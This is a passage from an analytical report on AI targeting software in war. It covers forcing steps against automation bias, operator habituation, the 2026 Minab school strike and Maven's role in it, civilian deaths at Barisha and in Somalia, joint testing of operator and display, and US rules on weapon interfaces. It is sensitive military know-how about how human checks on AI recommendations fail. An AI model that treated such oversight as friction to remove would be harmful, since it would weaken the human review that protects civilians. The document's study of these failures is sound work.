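| Incoming missile | 50% | 20 | 57% |

The check is worthwhile for a fixed site if even one recommendation in 250 is wrong, but for an incoming missile only if most of the warnings are false. These thresholds are quite sensitive to the share of errors the check catches. If it caught 5 percent of the errors at a fixed site instead of 40, and nothing else changed, it would be worthwhile only above an error rate of about 3 percent.

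The weights given to each kind of error are the hardest numbers to agree on. Someone who thinks wrongly attacking a bus is as bad as missing 200 launchers, rather than 20, will want far more checks, and no experiment can settle which number is right.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

With no time pressure, this calculation suggests checking nearly everything. The best reason not to is that attention is limited, and a check that appears every time may soon catch very little. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A targeting display could base this selective friction on information the software already has.

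| Trigger | What the operator has to do | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction set contains several labels | Say what rules out each civilian one | Wrong labels that the model is sure of |
| Sensors disagree | Open both images | Objects that fool every sensor |
| The data are older than a set limit | Look for a newer image | Wrong labels on fresh images |
| The scene is unlike the training data | Ask a second analyst for an independent label | Mistakes in familiar scenes |

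In each case, the step gets the operator to look at evidence that bears on the particular doubt, which a generic prompt such as "Are you sure?" doesn't do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that the triggers flag 200, including 35 of the wrong ones. If each check takes 30 seconds and operators catch 40 percent of the errors they check, checking all 1,000 takes 8 hours and 20 minutes and catches 20 errors. Checking only the flagged ones takes 1 hour and 40 minutes and catches 14. If operators were more careful because checks were rare, and caught 60 percent, they would catch 21 errors in a fifth of the time it takes to check everything.

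The other 15 errors would pass without a check, and operators might take the lack of a prompt as a sign that the software's confidence was high. Real triggers could miss more errors than this. The weakest of Rainey's networks gave no warning for more than half of its wrong labels, and the overconfident Air Force missile detector would rarely have triggered a check based on low confidence.

A partial remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged recommendations. Checking 5 percent of the 800 would take 20 minutes and usually catch no errors, but over several weeks it would show whether the unflagged recommendations were as reliable as everyone assumed.

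### Air defense and planned strikes

The military case against slowing operators down is that AI is valuable largely because it saves time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, as saying that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days. If the Army reached its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour with Maven, a 30-second check on each would occupy eight or nine people in a cell of about 20 full-time. Checking one decision in five would occupy fewer than two.

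In air defense, a delay can kill the people being defended. A battery that waits 30 seconds to confirm a ballistic missile may lose its only chance to stop it.

The inquiry board thought a short wait would probably have led Patriot's computer to reclassify the Tornado. Delay alone can work here because new radar data keep arriving. It helps an analyst much less with a still photograph, which will be the same 30 seconds later.

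Even in air defense, the steps required before firing could depend on the type of threat. Of the ten tracks that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles in 2003, nine were real ballistic missiles, while the only track it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but commanders could reasonably have required an extra check only for tracks classified as anti-radiation missiles. The check would have taken half of the minute the crew had.

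The argument from speed is much weaker for planned strikes on fixed sites, because a warehouse will still be there 30 seconds later, and usually the next day. Thirty seconds on each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the 2026 Iran war would have added up to about 108 hours, or less than three hours a day across the whole force. Including targets that officers considered and rejected would raise the total, but the force would have had time for even several times as many checks. Fleeting targets, such as a launcher preparing to drive away, fall in between, and commanders will be tempted to treat every target as fleeting.

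### Proposals and military trials

Few proposals describe a forcing step for targeting software in detail. The closest is in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which describes a hypothetical case where command-and-control operators use AI analyses to detect hostile activity. If a drill with planted errors showed that many operators failed to compare the AI's conclusions with other data, the military might make them follow a checklist for every AI-generated threat analysis. The paper does not specify what the checklist would contain.

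In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph on military AI, Pfaff (2026) proposes judging a system partly by whether it supports sound reasoning under uncertainty. A forcing step would be one way to meet that standard. The War on the Rocks essay blames the institution rather than the software, arguing that if a command rewards speed, its staff will treat judgment as "friction to be minimized". That seems right, and it limits what designers can do, because a commander who dislikes a forcing step can probably have it switched off.

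No published trial seems to have had service members use a targeting display that forces them to think before they accept a recommendation. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made Israeli personnel evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully, but they did not have to use the explanations.

Some of the military-themed experiments on automation bias included a forcing step but didn't test its effect. Holbrook's participants and Kahn's West Point cadets gave their own answer before seeing the machine's advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so neither shows whether deciding first helped. But Holbrook's participants still gave in most of the time when the robot disagreed, so committing to an answer first isn't much protection for people who are unsure of it.

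### Learning to click through

People respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. *Who Does What*, a paper on the roles language models play in decisions, cites both "alert fatigue" among doctors and research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

The best long-term evidence comes from computer security. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites Vance and colleagues (2018), who used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to study how people react to security warnings. Over days and weeks, people paid less attention to the warnings and obeyed them less. Warnings whose appearance kept changing lost their effect more slowly.

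The forcing experiments were far too short to reveal this. Buçinca's workers spent about 15 minutes on the whole study, and Swaroop's spent 20 minutes on their puzzles. The fall in overreliance from 64 to 48 percent therefore comes from people who were new to the step. An analyst who has completed the same step 5,000 times may have learned to type "tube visible" and press Enter without checking.

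Such a check takes little time, but it leaves a record that somebody considered the case. A commander who reads "reviewed, reason given" may trust the nomination more than if there had been no check.

The software could check for signs of habituation. If the median time on a 30-second task falls to four seconds, or half the typed reasons are identical, the step has probably stopped working. Making checks less frequent and varying the question from case to case should help. It may also help to tie the step to the evidence, for example by having the analyst mark the launcher's tube on the photograph. The analyst can't do that with a stock phrase and has to look at the photograph, which gives them a chance to notice if there is no tube.

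## Errors in operational use

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. American records listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, but it had been a school for about ten years. If approving the target had required someone to look at a recent photograph, they would probably have seen a playground.

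Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN letter in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* for CNN. Iranian authorities had earlier told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

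### The records on one building

The Pentagon keeps its targets in MIDB, a database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors had pointed out problems with the system in 2020. Specialists enter a building as a possible target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. A former defense official told the Guardian's Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, that the record may then go unreviewed until planners consider a strike.

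The Minab entry went out of date between 2013 and 2016. CNN traced the change in satellite images, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the Xinhua news agency. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026 that adds more images.

| Date | Record | Effect on the target database |
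|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Image: the school and the base share one compound | The site is listed as military |
| 2016 | Image: a fence, and a separate entrance for the school | None |
| 2018 | Image: painted walls, a soccer pitch, playground markings | None |
| 2019 | An analyst's note that the site has changed | None, because the analyst's tool isn't linked to the database |
| December 2025 | Image: people apparently playing in the schoolyard | None |
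| Before the strike | Warnings that Iranian targets need re-vetting | The old entry stays in use |
| 28 February 2026 | Maven's list of recommended targets | The site is still listed as military |

Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should have shown the soccer pitch. The date is uncertain because other accounts describe intelligence more than ten years old, but an old label can remain in use after a newer photograph is taken if nobody compares them.

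Three sources told CNN that senior officials received warnings from the databases that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Two of them said commanders went ahead out of "expediency", under pressure to supply targets for the start of the war. Analysts had little time, so they first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces.

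That order makes sense for protecting troops, but it left the oldest records on fixed sites unchecked. A building can't move, so planners could have postponed the strike on the school until someone had checked its record. Instead, the school was one of more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours.

US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

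### The dispute over Maven

Early accounts of the Iran school strike mostly did not blame the software. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed the people who had built the target list over many years and missed the changes at the school. Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, since a simple internet search could have found the school. Another early article, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part.

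Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* raised the possibility, then still speculative, that Maven might have passed on the old label with "a false aura of analytical confidence" even if people had made the original error.

Bloomberg's September investigation supported part of it. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The investigators also cited outdated intelligence and staff cuts, so Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", goes further than the findings.

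These accounts are largely compatible. People gave the building its military label, and none of the accounts suggests that a vision model misidentified it. Maven then seems to have put that label on a new list, and some staff who used the list assumed that the software had checked it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, which may well be true but doesn't show how carefully that person checked.

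At Minab, staff apparently relied on Maven for a check that nobody had shown it could do. This differs from the automation bias in most experiments, where people follow an aid's recommendation. A score of 0.95 beside the target would not have helped if it measured how well the site matched the commander's priorities.

Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, because if the databases contained warnings, it is unclear why staff needed Maven to flag the problem. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as embedded in the Pentagon's target-development platform, but does not name the platform. The warnings may have stayed in the databases when planners generated their lists in Maven, or they may have appeared on the lists but been too general to help, since a message that all Iranian targets need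 updating doesn't single out a school.

If the warnings never reached Maven, its display failed to show them. But if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead anyway, the display had worked in this respect and the commanders were at fault.

### Palantir's response and the unpublished report

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, though, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. The function is meant to find reasons to disqualify the target and to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed".

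The new function covers much the same problem as the gap the investigators described, and Erfan treats it as a fix for that gap. But adding a safeguard after an accident doesn't prove that the earlier software was defective. The military may never have asked for such a check. The update does suggest that Palantir considered the check technically possible.

The function could have caught the error at Minab only if it searched beyond the target database, which held the same military label. It would have needed the analyst's 2019 note, current images or public information. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps.

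Palantir doesn't seem to have published how many bad targets the function catches. If it misses many, it could recreate the false reassurance that Bloomberg's sources described.

The Pentagon's findings could resolve much of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted them to the command in April. Cohen's sources said that by early July the command had not ordered the thorough intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have released it since.

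### What a display could have changed at Minab

| What went wrong | Main source of the problem | What a better display could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Databases | Nothing, until someone linked the systems |
| The military label was about ten years out of date | Databases, staffing | Show when a person last confirmed it |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Tempo | Keep each warning beside its target until approval |
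| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Staffing | Show that the review was missing |
| Staff expected Maven to find stale intelligence | Display, training | List which checks the software had run |

Of the three air-defense errors, the hidden history is most like what happened at Minab. A dated record of the label might have prompted someone to look at a newer image. As on the Vincennes, one system held the right information while people relied on another. The Pentagon had almost seven years to act on the analyst's note, though, while the Vincennes crew had minutes to notice the conflict.

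The building also remained a target unless someone removed it, so acceptance was the default. It is less clear whether the operators saw a category with no indication of its uncertainty, because CNN's sources describe explicit warnings.

Lowell reports that planners can sort the lists by measures such as distance to the target or the probability of destroying it. Sorting by the date someone last confirmed each target would be more useful than a general warning because it would show planners which entries to check first.

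According to Erfan's summary, by early 2026 the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. If that team had five ten-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people could spend half an hour on each target, while one person could spend three minutes. Three minutes might be enough to spot a playground in a photograph that was already open, but probably not to search several unconnected databases.

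The cuts also affected record-keeping and oversight of AI. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database as it reduced its civilian-protection staff. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Neither the loss of the database nor the vacancies are known to have directly affected the Minab target.

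The loss of targeting skills goes back further. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### A detected vehicle at Barisha

In an earlier case, a vision model reportedly detected a real vehicle. On an October night in 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in northwestern Syria. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven's model detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called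 in an attack.

The vehicle was about 300 meters from the raid. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, then opened another review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the strike was a mistake even though the model correctly detected a vehicle. The detection would count as a success in a test of the model, and even a well-calibrated score of 0.99 beside the box would have given no information about the people in the vehicle.

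The case resembles the air-defense error of showing a category without its uncertainty, except that the uncertainty here was about the vehicle's status, not its type. A label such as "vehicle, occupants unknown" would at least have kept that uncertainty visible.

The lack of information about the vehicle's earlier movements may also have mattered. The human observers hadn't noticed the vehicle, so the commander may have had little idea where it came from. A longer track might have shown an ordinary trip from an olive press, but it might also have shown a vehicle on a road near a raid in progress, which soldiers could easily interpret as reinforcements or an escape.

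No public account explains how the detection reached the commander, who could have seen it as a box on a screen or heard about it by radio. It is also unclear whether the commander had to confirm anything about the vehicle before attacking, so there isn't enough evidence to blame a default. Without the model's detection, a human observer might have spotted the vehicle a minute later and the commander might have made the same decision, or the men might have driven past unnoticed.

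### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Single cases can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compared the two years before and after Maven's computer vision arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts that The Intercept published. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from these counts.

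| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Maven's aims included finding more targets and striking them faster, so the software could have contributed to both parts of the increase.

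But the Trump administration also changed the rules. It declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and civilians would not be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar (2019), the surge in strikes began in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore includes part of the surge, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of the new rules.

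Maven's early problems make it even less likely to explain most of the increase. Operators in Somalia soon disconnected the first version. According to Manson's book, the earliest models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10 percent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. These models could have caused harm if people acted on their detections, but nobody has published how many of the 153 strikes used the models.

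*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), in the version Airwars published, concludes that there is no evidence the AI reduced harm. That is a fair reading of the counts, which don't show that it increased harm either. When Airwars and The Intercept asked about the findings, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians.

The counts are even weaker evidence about displays. A false detection, a hidden history or a default to accept could have contributed to a strike, but so could a commander's decision under the looser rules. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know what the operator saw before each strike and what the target turned out to be. If the Pentagon kept records of which strikes used Maven, it could at least compare them with other strikes under the same rules.

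Those records would also need reliable information about who died. In March 2019, the Pentagon still maintained that its strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians, while Amnesty International had documented 14 deaths in five strikes, according to The Intercept (2019). The US military had originally reported that a strike on 1 April 2018 killed five militants and no civilians. In April 2019, it acknowledged that the strike had killed two civilians and blamed a "reporting error" for the omission. If engineers had used the original report to check a model's labels, they could have counted a mistaken detection as correct.

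## Testing the operator and the display together

Reports on the strikes at Minab, at Barisha and in Somalia don't show how often operators catch a wrong label. A test can measure this because the testers know what every object is. But the test has to include operators, since a model's accuracy poorly predicts the accuracy of the person using it.

Suppose a model labels 100 objects "launcher" and 80 of them are launchers. An analyst who knows that the model makes mistakes accepts 75 of the right labels and rejects 17 of the 20 wrong ones, so 92 decisions are right. Engineers then supply a better model, which is right 90 times in 100. The analyst checks its labels less carefully, accepting 89 of the right ones and rejecting only one of the ten wrong ones. Now 90 decisions are right, two fewer than with the worse model.

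### Measuring the pair

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person uses the display. Testers need to compare it with the accuracy of similar people working without the detector and with that of the detector alone. If people using the detector do better than people without it, but no better than the detector alone, their review has not made the labels more accurate. The review may still help answer questions the detector can't, such as whether anyone lives next door.

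Joint accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes remain, so testers should count how many right labels and how many wrong labels the operator accepts. Suppose again that the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that a trusting operator accepts 76 of the right labels and 16 of the wrong ones. The operator catches only 4 of the aid's 20 errors, even though agreeing with it 92 percent of the time looks like good teamwork. The operator also rejects 4 real launchers, and so makes 80 right decisions, as many as the aid would have made alone.

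The table compares this operator with two others who use the same aid. Sensitivity (*d′*) here measures how well an operator tells right labels from wrong ones. The criterion (*c*) is lower for an operator who accepts them more readily.

| Operator | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the aid | Right decisions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
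| Trusting | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Suspicious | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Discerning | 74 | 8 | 82% | 86% | 1.69 | −0.59 |

The suspicious operator catches more errors than the trusting one but is slightly worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. A commander might still prefer the suspicious operator, who accepts 6 fewer wrong targets but misses 16 more launchers. If attacking one wrong target is as bad as missing 20 launchers, the benefit of avoiding those 6 far outweighs the harm of missing the 16. Joint accuracy doesn't reflect this difference in harm because it counts both mistakes equally.

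An operator who accepts a wrong label might have made the same mistake without the aid. The trusting operator, for example, might have taken 10 of those 16 objects for launchers anyway. To find out, testers can give similar operators the same images without the aid, or ask for an answer before the label appears. Asking first is also a forcing step, so it may change the behavior the testers want to measure.

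Good models make these tests harder because they make few errors for operators to catch. If an operator catches 4 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could be from about 8 to 42 percent. A model that is right 99 percent of the time would need about 2,000 detections to produce 20 errors. Testers could add wrong labels, but operators who see too many will become more suspicious than they would be in use. The test images also need some launchers that the model missed, since acceptance rates only cover objects that the model has boxed.

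### What trust questionnaires miss

It is much easier to ask operators how much they trust an aid. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 US Army drone operators an hour-long simulated mission with software that reported armored personnel carriers. The operators had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared, while also searching a crowded civilian area for another target. The software was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest. Two standard trust questionnaires given afterwards showed no difference between the groups.

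Some other results did differ. Operators with the more accurate software were more likely to agree that it was consistent and that they trusted it over their own judgment when uncertain. An analysis that took fatigue into account also found more trust in the more accurate software, especially among the most tired operators. But this is weak evidence, because the analysis split 22 people into six groups.

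The study can't rule out an effect of accuracy on trust. The researchers had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment and they tested only 22, which gave them about a 60 percent chance of detecting the large effect they expected. The operators may also have had too little experience of the software to notice the difference in accuracy. If a mission contained ten reports, for example, one group would have seen one false report and the other three.

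Wilson and colleagues recorded how operators used the software, including their clicks on its suggested targets, but published no results on this. The study therefore can't establish whether operators behaved differently in cases where their questionnaire answers were similar.

Operators' stated trust in an aid probably differs sometimes from how they use it. A questionnaire records their general opinion, but they accept or reject detections one at a time. An operator who distrusts the aid may accept its labels because the queue is long, and one who trusts it may open a second image because the unit's procedures require it.

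A higher trust score isn't necessarily better, either. At the Army workshop that the National Academies summarized, Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech described a study that gave people more of the information behind an AI's suggestions. They trusted its abilities less, but they were better at noticing its mistakes and did the task better.

Interviews can still help designers decide what to build. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab and its military partners interviewed drone crews and analysts for Smart Sensor, software that lets surveillance drones search on their own. They developed features to help people notice the machine's errors, including a "competency measure" that adjusts a model's confidence based on whether it has trained on the task at hand. This measure might have flagged the overconfident Air Force missile detector. But the team's 2022 summary doesn't include results showing whether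 users caught more errors.

### Errors that nobody records

Operators could learn when to distrust an aid if they found out which of their decisions were wrong, but in war they often don't find out. Suppose the military strikes all 92 objects that the trusting operator accepted, and later evidence exposes only 2 of the 16 mistakes. As far as the operator knows, 90 of the 92 labels were right, or 98 percent, when the true figure is 83 percent. The operator also never learns that 4 of the 8 rejected objects were launchers. Official reports don't always help. The first report on the April 2018 strike in Somalia left out both civilian deaths.

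To give operators better feedback, a unit could randomly sample accepted and rejected detections and ask people outside the targeting cell to identify the objects. These reviewers would need other sources, since the original photograph might mislead them too. Some cases would remain unresolved, and the unit should count them as unknown rather than assume the operator was right.

Heather Frase, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Army workshop that the military should store and share data on how AI performs after deployment. She pointed out that AI products lack the history of testing and gradual change that radar has built up over about 80 years. For a targeting display, the data would need to include the operator's decision as well as the model's label.

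### Training with known errors

Training can give operators the feedback they lack in war. An instructor shows them images with some right and some wrong labels, lets them decide, and then reveals what each object was. Operators learn what the model's mistakes look like, perhaps a crane with its arm raised or a truck under netting, and the instructor learns how many errors each person catches.

It's less certain that training makes people more discerning. A course could turn the trusting operator in the table into either of the other two, both of whom catch more errors. The instructor must also count the real launchers the operator rejects to know whether the operator has become better at judging labels or just more reluctant to accept them.

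Wilson and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and Wiegmann suggesting that people lose trust in an aid when it makes a mistake on something that looks easy. A course full of obvious mistakes could therefore teach operators to dismiss the aid. It would also give them little practice with mistakes that people would also make.

No published trial seems to have measured how such training affects operators of a targeting display that uses machine learning. The Patriot training that followed the 2003 shootdowns is a loose comparison, and it didn't prevent similar incidents in later tests. A retrained model can also make new kinds of mistakes, which operators who practiced on the old ones may not recognize.

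Units could also plant errors during normal work, as the proposal for reliance drills suggests. This would test operators under real workloads, but the software would have to stop a planted target from reaching a weapon. Operators who know about the drills might also dismiss a real problem as another test.

### What the rules require of the interface

The main US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example because it clearly shows which actions they must take and which the system will take. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address part of what went wrong in the second Patriot shootdown, when the tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" without realizing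 they would fire.

The interface requirements in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) don't include a confidence score, a second possible label or the age of a photograph. A display might satisfy the requirement for feedback on system status by showing that the model is running, even if nobody has tested the model in snow. The 2012 version required "traceable" feedback, which sounds closer to showing where the information came from. But the 2023 version separately requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit.

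The directive also requires realistic testing, further tests when the system changes, and certification that operators have had suitable training. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the interface and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to testing the operator and display together, but the directive sets no minimum for how many errors operators must catch. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this senior review.

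The directive may not cover decision-support software, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It would normally cover a gunsight that draws boxes around possible targets, as part of a weapon. Maven Smart System proposes targets and matches them with weapons but has no weapon of its own, so it is much less clear whether the directive covers it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons. But its proposed definition of an autonomous weapon requires the software to select and engage targets without further human intervention. A display that waits for an analyst to press "Accept" wouldn't meet that definition, even if the analyst accepted everything. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that AI now automates or advises on steps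 before and after a weapon fires, which rules centered on the weapon may not address.

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version. The memorandum also asked for standardized methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days. It defines reliability as a property of the system, so a method could meet that definition without measuring how well people use the system.

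The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the relevant sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to software like Maven. However, a general duty to exercise judgment wouldn't specify what to put on the screen.

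The US human-engineering standard MIL-STD-1472 gives more detailed design rules for military equipment in general, including those for legible text, color coding and alarms. A display could follow such rules closely and still show a wrong label.

Allied policies are broader. Britain's 2022 policy on defense AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and NATO's 2021 principles include making AI understandable and traceable. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, compares American, British and NATO positions on AI targeting. It ends with five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide any.

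### Who does the testing

Directive 3000.09 gives much of the work to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons perform in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. In December, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, wanted more testing.

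The Chief Digital and AI Office, which issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, has also moved. It is now under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and concentrates on carrying out Hegseth's AI strategy, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The move puts testing guidance and the push for faster adoption under the same official. This needn't weaken testing, since the directive already had the research chief oversee tests during development.

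In October 2026, auditors reported on how the Pentagon applies its own AI guidelines. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials said AI weapons and other projects don't always follow the guidelines closely. The projects the auditors surveyed included target recognition. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) says that nearly half of the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI was unfinished.

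A shortage of testers is likely to affect tests of the operator and display together more than tests of the model alone. At 30 seconds per image, one operator would need almost 17 hours to judge 2,000 detections, and a useful test needs many operators. A computer can score the model on the same images without any operators.
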